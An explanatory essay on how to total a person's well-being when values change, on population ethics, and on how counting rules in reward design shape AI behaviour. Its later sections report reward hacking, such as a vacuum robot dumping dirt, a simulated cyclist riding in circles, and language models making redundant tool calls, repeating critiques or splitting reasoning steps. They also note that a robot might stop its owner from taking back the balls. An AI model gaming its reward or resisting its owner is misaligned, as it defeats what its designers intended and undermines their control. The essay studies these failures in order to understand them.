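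Suppose that a life goes well when the person's desires are satisfied, and that in spring Bob wanted a museum to exhibit his stamp collection. In December a museum exhibits the stamps, which he sold to it, but he no longer cares. Some philosophers would say that his spring went better than anyone could have known at the time, because the desire he had then was later satisfied. But under Heathwood's requirement, the exhibition is worth nothing to Bob, because he lost the desire before it was satisfied.

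Each view has some merit. People want their projects to succeed, not merely to die believing that they will, which suggests that later events can bear on how well their working years went. Heathwood's requirement rules out any such benefit from success after death. But if we count that benefit, we can never reach a final total. On December 31 we still couldn't say how good Bob's year had been, because a museum might open a stamp room decades later.

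On June 14, Bob may begin to wish that he had never collected stamps. If every desire counted, including desires about the past, each stamp he added would be worth +1 for satisfying the old desire and −1 for frustrating the new one, so his total would be 0. Heathwood's requirement excludes the new desire because Bob didn't have it when he added the stamps.

Excluding it seems right for stamps. The case of a woman who served a cruel regime in her youth, enjoyed it, and is now horrified is harder, because her horror doesn't seem to be a mere mistake about how much she enjoyed herself. But she can coherently think that those years were pleasant for her and that she did great wrong in them. If so, she now rejects how she acted, and the measure of how well off she was can stay the same. So even on a desire theory, the case for letting later events revise an earlier total is stronger than the case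 for letting later desires revise it.

### Putting two selves on one scale

So far, both Bobs have scored each stamp added or removed as 1 or −1. Suppose new Bob multiplies his scores by ten, giving −10 for adding a stamp and +10 for removing one. His row total becomes −1,500. The equally weighted total falls from 0 to (150 − 1,500)/2 = −675, and the concurrent total rises from 250 to 200 + 500 = 700. New Bob's scores now have much more effect on both totals than old Bob's, although the rescaling doesn't change new Bob's choices.

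If the scores are amounts of pleasure, the factor of ten may be real because new Bob feels things more strongly. If we infer the scores from choices, we need a way to put both Bobs on one scale. Pettigrew goes through several methods that economists and philosophers have devised for comparing different people or moral theories.

The simplest way to put a person's old and new utilities on a common scale is the zero-one rule, which gives each self's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1. Another is what Pettigrew calls the fixed interval solution, which finds a difference between two outcomes that matters as much to the person now as it did before and uses it as the unit. The two methods can disagree. Suppose Bob has to book a day out, his old and new selves get equal weight, and he is sure he prefers a film to a walk by exactly as much as he always did.

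| | Stamp fair | Film | Walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old Bob | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| New Bob, on an arbitrary scale | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Average by the zero-one rule | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 | (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6 | (0 + 0.67)/2 ≈ 0.33 |
| Average by the fixed interval | (10 + 0)/2 = 5 | (2 + 6)/2 = 4 | (0 + 4)/2 = 2 |

The film beats the walk by 2 for old Bob but by only 1 on new Bob's arbitrary scale, so holding this interval fixed means doubling new Bob's numbers. The stamp fair then wins, whereas the film wins under the zero-one rule. The results differ because old Bob had one great passion, while nothing matters very much to new Bob, and the zero-one rule stretches new Bob's mild preferences until they span as much as old Bob's strong ones.

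Under the zero-one rule, merely imagining something worse can also change the result. Pettigrew describes a man called Michael who keeps imagining more horrifying possibilities. Each one becomes his new 0 and raises the score of everything else, including lemon ice cream. If new Bob imagined something 27 points worse than the stamp fair on his own scale, the fair's score would rise from 0 to 27/30 = 0.9 for him. Its average would then be 0.95, against 0.6 for the film, so the rule would favor the fair.

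The philosopher Jacob Ross proposed comparing moral theories by finding outcomes whose value they agree on. Perhaps we could apply this to Bob by finding two outcomes that he values as he always did. Pettigrew thinks this fails for people whose values change. He imagines Aneri, who is choosing between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer, and who will come to value conformity more if she joins the police. She will still value chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but a complete outcome includes her job as well as her ice cream, and she will value every complete outcome differently. The difference in value between having chocolate and having vanilla can stay constant, but that fixes only a unit for her scale, not a zero.

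The missing zero doesn't affect Bob's choice of ticket, because both of his selves exist whichever one he buys, so adding a constant to new Bob's scores would raise all three averages equally. Aneri's choice is different because it determines which later self will exist. Suppose she currently scores the police job 3 and the conservation job 6. As a police officer she would score her own job 7, and as a conservation officer she would score hers 6. With equal weights, the police job averages 5 and the conservation job 6. If we move the police officer's zero so that her 7 becomes 10, the police job averages 6.5 and wins, even though nothing about Aneri has changed.

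Pettigrew's proposal, the matching intervals solution, fixes both. A person compares how far her valuation of one thing has risen or fallen with how much she used to prefer one thing to another. For example, Bob might judge that the film and the walk have each risen by as much as he used to prefer the film to the walk, a difference of 2. New Bob's scores are then 4 for the film, 2 for the walk and −2 for the stamp fair. The averages are 4 for the fair, 3 for the film and 1 for the walk, so the fair ranks first, as it did with the fixed interval.

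The method relies on Bob remembering how strongly he used to feel. His memory is probably reliable enough over a few months. After thirty years, his present values may distort it, in which case new Bob would be setting the scale for both old Bob and new Bob.

### Choices that change the chooser

The economist John Harsanyi suggested comparing people by empathy, asking yourself whether you would rather be Ben with one outcome or Camille with another. Bob could likewise ask whether he would rather be his old self at a stamp fair or his new self at the cinema. But in *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that we can't do this for some of our most important choices. Some experiences teach us what we could not have known without them, and some also change what we care about. Becoming a parent may do both. A childless person then has to choose between her present and future values, and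 she can't imagine the future ones well enough to score anything by them.

One answer is to treat the unknown valuation like any other uncertainty. The blog post on Paul's work assigns probabilities to the utilities a person might come to have, as well as to states of the world. Suppose someone thinks she has a 70 per cent chance of valuing parenthood at 6 and a 30 per cent chance of valuing it at −4. Its expected value is then 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3, which she can compare with, say, 2 for staying childless. She might base the percentages on what parents tell her.

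Paul doubts that a person can learn enough about herself from figures about other parents, and she thinks that a choice based on them would not be authentic. She suggests asking instead whether you want to discover what your new life and new self would be like. That may be good advice, but it settles the conflict between valuations by using your present one, since the wish to discover is a wish you have now.

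It is also unclear how much transformative choices differ from ordinary ones. Mathony and Messerli compared people's predictions of their own happiness after transformative and ordinary events and found them about equally inaccurate. If that is right, the effect of parenthood on happiness may be no harder to predict than the effects of many choices we think we can make sensibly. Paul's question about which values should count would remain open.

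Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that new values may come from within or from outside forces, and that philosophers have hardly considered what this means for a person's autonomy. Pettigrew's paper on nudging uses his weighted average to develop a replacement for Thaler and Sunstein's test. Suppose a nudge leads someone into a way of life that she would score −5 beforehand and +3 afterwards. Her latest valuation is positive, but with equal weights the average is −1, so her earlier valuation can still rule out the nudge.

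That gives her some protection, but only against weak influence. If the same nudge made her enthusiastic enough to score the new life +8, the average would be +1.5, and the new life would pass. A weighted average limits how much a manufactured valuation counts, but it does not account for how she came to have it.

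## Comparing options without a running total

After June 14, Bob has four totals for the same stamps (250, 150, 0 and −150). PlatypusNinja would drop them all and look only at the difference each option makes from now on. *Total Utility is Illusionary* recommends this mainly to a government that wants to do as much good as possible for its people, and calls it "delta utilitarianism", after the mathematical symbol for a change.

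A commenter replies that choosing by differences and choosing by totals are equivalent. This is right under two conditions.

### When the past cancels

Let $P$ be everything Bob has accumulated so far, and let $F_A$ and $F_B$ be what he will get from now on if he chooses option $A$ or option $B$. If he uses one fixed valuation, and the value of a period is the sum of the values of its parts, then

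$$(P+F_A)-(P+F_B)=F_A-F_B .$$

Suppose Bob has 13 units and can either see a film, worth 10, or add a stamp, worth 1. His total will be 23 or 14, so the film is better by 9. If the hypnotist first adds a hundred billion units to his logbook, the film is still better by 9. A commenter notes that we can use differences to rank two options even when their totals are infinite, but doubts that this helps much.

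The past cancels because it is the same whichever option Bob chooses. It can still have value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives a version of a case by Parfit. You wake up in hospital with amnesia. Either you had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, or you will have nine hours of it tomorrow. Most people would hope for the ten hours that are already over, although nine hours would mean less pain. The past doesn't cancel here, because it differs between the two possibilities. Someone who ignores the past when making decisions can therefore still think that nine hours would be better.

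The condition about adding is Nebel's Independence axiom again, which lets us ignore whatever two lives have in common. It fails if we judge a life by its average, because we then can't choose between two futures without knowing the past they share. Suppose a woman has lived forty years at 8 units a year, and can have either ten more years at 7 or one more year at 9. The ten years would add 70 units and the single year only 9. But the ten years would bring her lifetime average to 390/50 = 7.8, and the single year would bring it to 329/41 ≈ 8.02, so the single year is better by that standard. If her first forty years had been at 4, the averages would be 4.6 and 4.1, and she should take the ten years.

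Velleman's politician also needs to consider his past, because an election victory adds more to his life if he struggled for it. He can still compare options by the difference each makes, but that difference depends on what came before.

Choosing by differences needs only an interval scale if both options last equally long, but the woman's options last ten years and one year. If we raise the zero by 7, they are worth 0 and 2 instead of 70 and 9, so the one-year option becomes the better one. We therefore still need a real zero when a choice affects how long someone lives, even if we leave out the past.

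### A thousand small improvements

Comparing options one step at a time can leave an agent much worse off than when it started, even if its values never change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", a man who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth taking. At setting 1,000 he has $10 million but is in excruciating pain, and he would much rather be back at 0.

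This couldn't happen if his weekly comparisons came from a single valuation $V$ of the settings. The differences would then add up to $V(1000)-V(0)$, as Bob's gains and losses of stamps do, and a thousand gains can't add up to a loss. So he can ignore what he has already received, but he still has to consider where a series of steps will lead him.

### Selling the album

Bob has 150 stamps left, and a dealer offers to take them all. Leaving the money aside, selling is worth +150 by his new valuation, −150 by his old one, and 0 if he weights the two equally. This calculation uses none of his past totals, so he no longer has to decide whether the stamps he added in spring gave him "false utility". He still has to choose which valuation to use for the sale.

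PlatypusNinja would use the valuation Bob has when he decides, so Bob should sell. Looking only at differences doesn't justify that choice, because one can calculate them just as easily with any of the other rules for choosing a valuation.

Using the current valuation can also cost an agent money. Suppose Bob expects to like stamps again in September. In July the dealer buys the album for money Bob values at 100 units, and in September sells it back for 120 units' worth. Bob gains 150 + 100 = 250 by his July valuation and 150 − 120 = 30 by his September one, so he accepts both deals. He ends up with the same album and 20 units' worth less money. This resembles what philosophers call a money pump, a series of trades that each look attractive but together only lose the trader money. Accepting both deals isn't necessarily a mistake, because a summer without the album may be worth 20 units to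 him.

### The two-stage example

PlatypusNinja extends the rule to groups. A government making a decision should count only the people who exist at that time, and score the options by what they value then. Its scores will change as people are born, die and change their minds. PlatypusNinja accepts that this makes the method "explicitly inconsistent over time", but thinks that any group's values are inconsistent over time and that a good decision method has to handle this.

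A commenter on *Total Utility is Illusionary* shows the harm the inconsistency can cause. Alice is alive, and Brian (Bob in the comment) will be born soon. Someone must choose between $u$ and $v$ before his birth, and between $x$ and $y$ after it.

| | $u$ | $v$ | $x$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Brian | −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Both together | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Before the birth only Alice counts, so the rule selects $u$, by 1 to 0. Afterwards both count, and it selects $y$, by 1 to 0. We can compare this plan with the others by adding up the columns.

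| Plan | Alice | Brian | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ then $y$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $v$ then $x$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $u$ then $x$ | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| $v$ then $y$ | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Choosing stage by stage gives 1 to Alice and 1 to the pair. Choosing $v$ and then $x$ would raise both figures to 2 without making Brian worse off. So the rule leads to a worse result by both the standard it uses before the birth and the one it uses afterwards.

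The commenter compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two parties does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if they both cooperated. Here the parties are the decision-maker before the birth and the decision-maker after it. Choosing $v$ takes 1 unit from Alice, and choosing $x$ takes 1 unit from the pair, but each choice gives the other party 2 units.

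Foresight doesn't help, because a later decision-maker who ignores the past can't repay a favour. Suppose the earlier decision-maker chooses $v$, hoping to get $x$ in return. By the time of the later decision, $v$ is in the past and cancels out, so the rule still selects $y$. The earlier decision-maker can predict this and so chooses $u$.

The example also shows time inconsistency, which occurs when a rule recommends a plan and later recommends abandoning it, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Before the birth, the best plan for Alice is $u$ then $x$. Once Brian exists, the rule rejects $x$. If we counted both people from the start, we would choose $v$ then $y$ and have no reason to change course, but Alice would get nothing from it.

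### What a binding plan changes

Another commenter imagines a robot that always takes the action with the greatest benefit for existing people. Before Brian is born, someone asks it to commit to $v$ then $x$. The commenter has the robot refuse because it sees no benefit for anyone who exists yet. But a reply points out that the commitment would give Alice 2 units instead of 1, so the robot should accept by its own rule.

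This works only if the robot can commit to nothing other than $v$ then $x$. A robot that could commit to any plan would choose $u$ then $x$, which gives Alice 3 units and Brian −3. That commitment would make its behaviour consistent by letting the values it has before the birth decide everything. Such a robot would choose $v$ then $x$ only if the later decision-maker also had some say in the plan.

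That matters less when the later preference is only a brief temptation. In Pettigrew's example, someone at 1pm wants to spend five minutes on social media. He would rather not log on than spend thirty minutes, but he knows that once he logs on he will want the thirty. If he relies on foresight, he stays off, which is his second choice. If he installs an app that logs him out after five minutes, he gets his first choice minus the cost of the app.

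Bob could also make a plan and keep to it, an approach known as resolute choice. Pettigrew objects that someone who adopted a plan for his whole life could never act on new values. If Bob had resolved in spring to collect stamps forever, he would still be collecting them after June 14.

A binding plan can also be unfair to someone who doesn't exist yet. Broome's *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996) considers parents who have one child and might have another. The numbers in his example are levels of lifetime well-being.

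| Option | Each parent | First child | Second child | Existing three | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 4 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 15 |
| $b$ | 4 | 5 | not born | 13 | 13 |
| $c$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |

If the parents count only people who exist, they should prefer $a$ to $c$ until the second child is conceived and $c$ to $a$ from then on. Broome finds it implausible that they should work towards $a$ until conception and then against it. They could avoid the switch by committing to $a$ in advance, but the economist Partha Dasgupta asked whether such a commitment would be ethically defensible even if it were possible. Broome thinks the most plausible answer is no. The second child will exist under both $a$ and $c$, so her well-being should count in the choice between them.

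Dasgupta proposed a procedure that takes this into account. The parents first compare the options that contain the same people, counting everyone equally, so $c$ beats $a$ by 16 to 15. They then compare $c$ with $b$ from the point of view of the existing family. If they give no weight to the unborn child at this step, $b$ wins by 13 to 12, so they don't have a second child. Applied to Alice and Brian, the procedure would count Brian from the start, because he is born whatever happens, and it would choose $v$ then $y$.

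Broome is not convinced, because the existing family ranks $a$ above $c$, yet under the procedure they should prefer $c$. It is then hard to see what purpose their ranking serves.

### Leaving out people who don't exist yet

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. It implies the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population, however happy, a better one is possible in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. PlatypusNinja believes that counting only existing people solves this problem.

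Suppose ten people have lives worth 100 units each. We could add 20,000 people with lives worth 0.1 units each, but this would also reduce the value of the original ten lives to 0.1 each. The total would rise from 1,000 to 2,001, so a total utilitarian has to call the change an improvement. If we count only the ten people who exist when we decide, the change is a loss of 999 units, and we reject it.

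Comparing differences avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if we leave out the new people. A commenter on *Total Utility is Illusionary* points out that we can set everyone's utility to zero at the time of the decision and still add up the changes for everybody, including the new people. The change is then worth 2,000 − 999 = +1,001, so we reach the Repugnant Conclusion again.

That step is controversial. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, calls the view that only presently existing people matter "presentism" and says that it has few, if any, serious defenders. She notes that one can construct versions of the Repugnant Conclusion using only present people. She also compares a future full of blissful lives with one full of hellish lives, where nobody in either future exists yet. A presentist has to call them equally good.

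PlatypusNinja could answer that people alive now would hate to leave a hell behind them, and that their preferences count. But then how much future people's suffering matters would depend on how much we happen to care about it.

Another commenter makes the same objection with a single child. A couple are going to have a baby at high risk of a serious genetic condition, which a new technology can prevent. If only the parents' utility counts, they should be willing to pay something, because they will probably be happier with a healthier child, but the commenter expects the amount to be too low. Suppose the technology costs the parents 5 units and is worth 3 to them and 50 to the child. The net benefit is 3 − 5 = −2 counting only the parents, so they shouldn't buy it, but +48 counting the child as well.

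Suppose doctors could cure the condition after the birth for 40 units. The child would then count, so the difference would be 53 − 40 = +13 and the parents should pay for the cure. Parents who foresee this will buy the prevention for their own sake, because it saves them 35 units. Here foresight makes up for leaving the child out of the calculation, which it couldn't do for Alice and Brian. But if there is no later cure, the parents' calculation omits the child's 50 units.

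One could try to ignore the past and still choose consistently over time. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist demographic norms and parenting rights*, studied rules that stay consistent through a series of choices, including choices that affect who will exist. He found that such rules lead to classical utilitarianism, and so to maximising a total, if distant ancestors are ethically irrelevant and we also accept a form of ethical liberalism and a weak continuity condition. Hammond thinks the best way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is to recognise that potential parents have a legitimate interest in the size of their own families.

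## What an AI does under different counting rules

Bob loses nothing by throwing away his logbook, but a programmer often needs a total because the AI will try to maximize it. The bucket machine in *Total Utility is Illusionary* could be counting either the times it has placed a ball in the bucket or the balls there now. To see how much this matters, we keep the machine's values fixed and change only how it counts.

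### The bucket robot

Suppose a robot has ten balls, an empty bucket and 100 steps. At each step it can put one ball in the bucket, take one out or do nothing. We assume it always finds the plan that maximizes whatever total we give it.

Under an event count, the robot scores 1 for each placement. After ten steps the bucket is full and there are no balls left to place, so the robot takes one out and puts it back. This takes two steps and adds 1 to the score. The robot can do it 45 times in the remaining 90 steps, for a total of 10 + 45 = 55. No plan scores higher, because $p$ placements and $q$ removals must satisfy $p-q\le 10$ and $p+q\le 100$, and adding these gives $p\le 55$.

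Under net change, the robot's score is the final number of balls minus the initial number, which is 10 for any plan that ends with a full bucket. So the robot has no reason to prefer filling the bucket at once to waiting until step 91.

For the time integral, we count the balls in the bucket after each step and add up the counts. The best plan is to fill the bucket immediately, which gives 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, and then leave it full for 90 steps, which gives another 900, for a total of 955.

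| Plan | Event count | Net change | Time integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the bucket, then remove and replace a ball 45 times | 55 | 10 | 910 |
| Place and remove one ball 45 times, then fill the bucket | 55 | 10 | 100 |
| Fill the bucket and guard it | 10 | 10 | 955 |
| Wait 90 steps, then fill the bucket | 10 | 10 | 55 |

All four plans end with a full bucket, so someone who checks only at the end can't tell which count the robot used. The first two plans are equally good by the event count. If the programmer wanted a full bucket, the first would do little harm, but the second keeps the bucket almost empty for 90 steps.

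### When someone empties the bucket

Now suppose someone tips all the balls out of the bucket and leaves them within the robot's reach. The table shows how each robot's score changes if it has been following its best plan. We assume the net-change robot filled the bucket early.

| | Emptied after step 50 | Emptied after step 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Event count | +5 | +2 |
| Net change | 0 | −5 |
| Time integral | −45 | −35 |

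The event-count robot gains when someone else empties the bucket, because it doesn't have to spend steps on removals. If someone did this every time the bucket was full, the robot could make 100 placements, so it has a reason to leave the bucket where people will knock it over.

The net-change robot loses nothing if it has time to refill the bucket. After step 95 it can put back only five balls, so it needs to guard the bucket only near the end.

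The time-integral robot loses points for every step at which the bucket isn't full. If someone empties the bucket at step 50, the robot scores 55 over the next ten steps instead of 100. Preventing a 10 per cent chance of this is worth 4.5 points on average. Guarding the balls loses the robot no points, because it has 90 spare steps and no better use for them. That is fine if it stops a clumsy visitor, but the robot has the same reason to stop the owner of the balls from taking them back.

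These results depend on whose removals count. If the net-change robot scored its own placements minus its own removals, it could score 20 if a visitor emptied the bucket at step 50. The behaviour in the table requires subtracting every ball that leaves the bucket, whoever takes it out.

### The cleaning robot and the cyclist

Russell and Norvig (1995) warn about event counts in *Artificial Intelligence*, using the example of an agent whose designers measure its success by the amount of dirt it cleans up. A clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning, clean it up quickly and get a good score. In a later version, from University of Washington course slides, a robot vacuum gets one point for each square it cleans, so it dumps dirt and cleans the same square again.

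The slides consider a penalty for dumping. In the bucket example, subtracting $c$ for each removal means that removing and replacing a ball earns $1-c$. At $c=0.5$ the robot still does it 45 times and scores 32.5. At $c=1$ counting events gives the same score as counting net change, so the robot is indifferent, and above 1 it stops. But a penalty covers only the acts that the designer thought of. A vacuum cleaner that loses points for dumping dirt could still leave the door open on a windy day to let more dirt in.

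Lecture slides from Drake University give an alternative that works like a time integral, awarding one point per clean square per time step and subtracting one for each move. Dirt then lowers the score wherever it came from. Russell and Norvig also thought the designer should measure how clean the floor is, but noted that this is harder than weighing the dirt. People probably keep using event counts partly because it is often easier to record that something happened than to keep checking the state they care about.

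The problem also arises in practice. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to balance and ride to a goal. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each step, and training aims to increase the sum of these rewards, called the return. They rewarded the cyclist for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because each lap earned rewards on the half that led towards the goal and no penalty on the other half.

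*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives a small example of this. A cyclist rides along a row of four positions with the goal at one end. Each move between neighbours has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal adds 100, so riding straight there from the far end earns 100 − 3 = 97. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, the direct ride earns 100 + 3 × 2 = 106. But a move forwards and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so a cyclist with unlimited time can always earn more by going back and forth for longer.

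### Bonuses that leave the best plan alone

Adding rewards to guide an agent in training is called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which bonuses are safe whatever the environment is like. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which could measure how close the cyclist is to the goal. If later rewards count for less by a factor $\gamma$ per step, the bonus for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ should be

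$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

To see why this is safe, follow any plan through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ and add up the discounted bonuses:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1})-\Phi(s_k)\big)=\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials in between cancel, as the levels did in the identity for net change. If $\gamma<1$ and the potentials are bounded, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so the bonuses add $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return. This amount depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every plan and doesn't change their ranking or the margins between them. Preserving the whole ranking is useful because training seldom finds the best plan.

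Klassen's example has no discounting, and its four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9. With the bonus, a move towards the goal gives a reward of −1 + 3 = 2 and a move away gives −1 − 3 = −4. Going forwards and back therefore gives a total of −2, the same as without the bonus.

Without discounting, the term $\Phi(s_n)$ doesn't vanish, so every plan has to end at the same potential. Klassen ensures this by requiring all plans to end in the same final state. The bucket robot's plans can end at different potentials. If the potential is the number of balls in the bucket, the robot gets a bonus of +1 for placing a ball and −1 for removing one, so a plan that ends with a full bucket gets a bonus 10 points higher than one that ends with an empty bucket. If we subtracted a point for each ball left at the end, every plan would get a total bonus of 0. So the net-change robot fills its bucket only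 because its bonus is totalled while the balls are still inside.

The $\gamma$ in front of $\Phi(s')$ also matters. Suppose we discount by $\gamma$ but reward the plain change, $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. Over an unlimited future, rearranging the sum gives

$$-\Phi(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\big(\Phi(s_1)+\gamma\,\Phi(s_2)+\gamma^2\,\Phi(s_3)+\dots\big).$$

Apart from the constant, this is a discounted time integral of the potential. A net-change robot that discounts therefore scores higher if the bucket fills early and stays full. With $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 steps, filling the bucket at once scores about 9.6, and waiting until the last ten steps scores about 3.9. Without discounting, both score 10.

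Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Unless we know more about the environment, any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may make a worse plan look best. Many event bonuses are still harmless in particular cases. For example, if the balls stuck to the bottom of the bucket, we could safely reward each placement.

The result leaves the choice of potential open. According to Klassen, the ideal potential of a state is the return that the best plan would get from there, because the agent could then judge each move by its immediate reward. Nobody knows that return before training, but a rough estimate may help. In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid, gets a reward of -1 per step, and moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.8 and at random otherwise. It should therefore make about 0.8 squares of progress per step, so the researchers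 estimated its return as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

### Language models that repeat themselves

Language models now get rewards for calling tools, writing critiques and reasoning in steps, all of which are easy to count. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one version of training that used an event count, rewarding every tool call whether or not it was useful. The model learned to make a very large number of calls, many of them redundant.

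*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) reports a similar failure in a small language model trained to answer chemistry questions with tools. One version of the reward measured recall, the share of necessary tool calls that the model made, with no penalty for unnecessary ones. The model made 98 per cent of the necessary calls by making 18.3 calls per question, when about 3.2 were needed. Half of its calls repeated a tool it had already used. In 97 per cent of cases it used up its allowance of calls without answering.

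Unlike the bucket robot, the model earned nothing extra for repeating a call. But repeats carried no penalty, so trying everything was a safe way to avoid missing a necessary call. The researchers then added a reward term for precision, the share of the model's calls that were necessary. They report that this term alone was enough to bring the number of calls within 0.1 of the number needed, and the model always finished.

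In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model wrote critiques and earned a reward when they resembled critiques by people. When the reward was for recall, the model wrote far too many. The researchers switched to a score that combines recall and precision, but late in training the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its reward for the critiques went up while its reward for the final outcome went down. Precision doesn't prevent this if every copy of a good critique counts as another good critique, which is presumably what happened. To fix it, the researchers had the scoring system check for repeated arguments first.

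Dividing by the number of events can lead a model to produce more events or fewer. In *ScalePRM* (2025), some rewards depended partly on the share of a solution's steps that a second model judged correct. The models broke simple operations into many small steps. If three of four steps are right, the share is 75 per cent, but splitting the three correct steps into thirty raises it to 30/31, or 97 per cent, even though the mistake remains. Another version gave credit for correct steps and divided it by the number of steps. The models then put their whole solution into a single step, which scored 1/1. *Stop Summation* (2025) found a similar shift to one very long step when the comparison used in training penalised solutions with more steps.

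A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, reports both patterns from several studies, and neither made the answers more accurate. Repeating a critique or splitting up a calculation served no other purpose, so the counting rule probably caused both. These cases don't show that a trained model cares about its score as the bucket robot does, because training may only have strengthened habits that happened to earn reward.

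### Steps and seconds

Most of these totals count in steps, and a step can take any amount of time. Suppose an agent discounts by $\gamma=0.99$ per step. If it gets a reward of 1 at every step forever, its return is

$$1+0.99+0.99^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-0.99}=100.$$

If an agent has an effective horizon of about 100 steps and takes one step a second, its horizon is about 100 seconds. On a faster machine that takes ten steps a second, the same program has a horizon of about 10 seconds.

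A change in speed can reverse an agent's choices even if its rewards and discount factor stay the same. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 per step can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 10 in a minute. At one step a second, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 5.5, so the agent waits. At ten steps a second, it is worth 10 × 0.99⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02, so the agent takes the reward of 1.

To keep the agent as patient as before, we have to discount by clock time. If a delay of one second should reduce the value of a reward by 1 per cent, a delay of a tenth of a second should multiply it by $0.99^{0.1}\approx 0.999$. The effective horizon is then about 1,000 steps, which is again 100 seconds.

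The right discount depends on what it is for. If it reflects the chance that someone will switch off the machine in the next second, it should apply per second of clock time. If it reflects the agent's impatience as it experiences time, and the agent has more experience per hour when it runs faster, a discount per step may be more accurate.

Without discounting, summing utility over steps rewards an agent for running more steps. In 100 seconds, the time-integral robot scores 955 at one step a second and 55 + 990 × 10 = 9,955 at ten steps a second. The second score is more than ten times the first, although the bucket was full for 99 seconds instead of 90. If the robot could buy a faster processor, this total would give it a strong reason to do so.

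If we multiply each count by the length of the step, the slow robot scores 955 ball-seconds and the fast one 995.5. The difference is fair, because the fast robot filled the bucket sooner. Summing over clock time therefore gives an agent a reason to run faster only when speed helps it do something.

The effect of speed reverses when the rewards are negative. When utility is counted per step, an agent that loses 1 unit each step until it finishes a task would score better on a slower machine that takes fewer, longer steps, provided it could still finish in the same number of seconds. It would gain nothing from slowing down if utility were counted by clock time instead.

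### When a sum of rewards is the right objective

We have assumed that the designer's goal can be expressed as a sum of rewards. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that every goal can, an idea known as the reward hypothesis. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet to be expressed this way.

They describe a goal as a ranking of histories. A history is a sequence of transitions, each made up of what the agent observes and what it then does. Since the outcome may be uncertain, the ranking also covers lotteries over histories. Four of their axioms are the usual ones for choice under risk. Completeness and Transitivity are the same conditions as for Nebel's rods, applied to lotteries. The other two are:

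- **Independence:** mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change their ranking.
- **Continuity:** if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

The four axioms give a utility $u(h)$ for each history $h$. The reward for a transition is then the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards trivially add up to the utility, but to calculate them, the agent may have to remember everything that has happened.

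The fifth axiom makes the reward depend on the latest transition alone. Take two possible futures, $A$ and $B$, and put the same transition $x$ in front of both. The axiom, which Bowling and his co-authors call temporal $\gamma$-indifference, requires the difference in value between the futures to change by a factor $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1:

$$u(x\cdot A)-u(x\cdot B)=\gamma(x)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big).$$

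Now let $B$ be the empty history, with $u=0$, and write $r(x)$ for the utility of $x$ on its own. This gives

$$u(x\cdot A)=r(x)+\gamma(x)\,u(A).$$

Applying the formula again to $A$, and repeating this at each later step, turns the utility into a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues prove that such a sum exists exactly when all five axioms hold. Because $\gamma(x)$ can vary between transitions, their theorem also covers discounting by elapsed time. For example, a one-second step can have the factor 0.99 and a ten-second step the factor $0.99^{10}$.

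The rewards are unique except for their unit, so we can't move their zero by adding a constant to each one. Klassen's cyclist, for example, gets a reward of −1 for each move. If we add 2 to the reward for every move, riding around forever becomes better than reaching the goal. As with the concert and the walk, the zero matters because the histories can differ in length.

All three bucket robots satisfy the five axioms. The event-count robot gets a reward of 1 for placing a ball, the net-change robot gets the change in the number of balls, and the time-integral robot gets the number of balls at each step (as long as the robot's observations at each step include these things). So the axioms imply that some sum of rewards will express a goal, but they don't help a designer choose between counting placements and counting balls.

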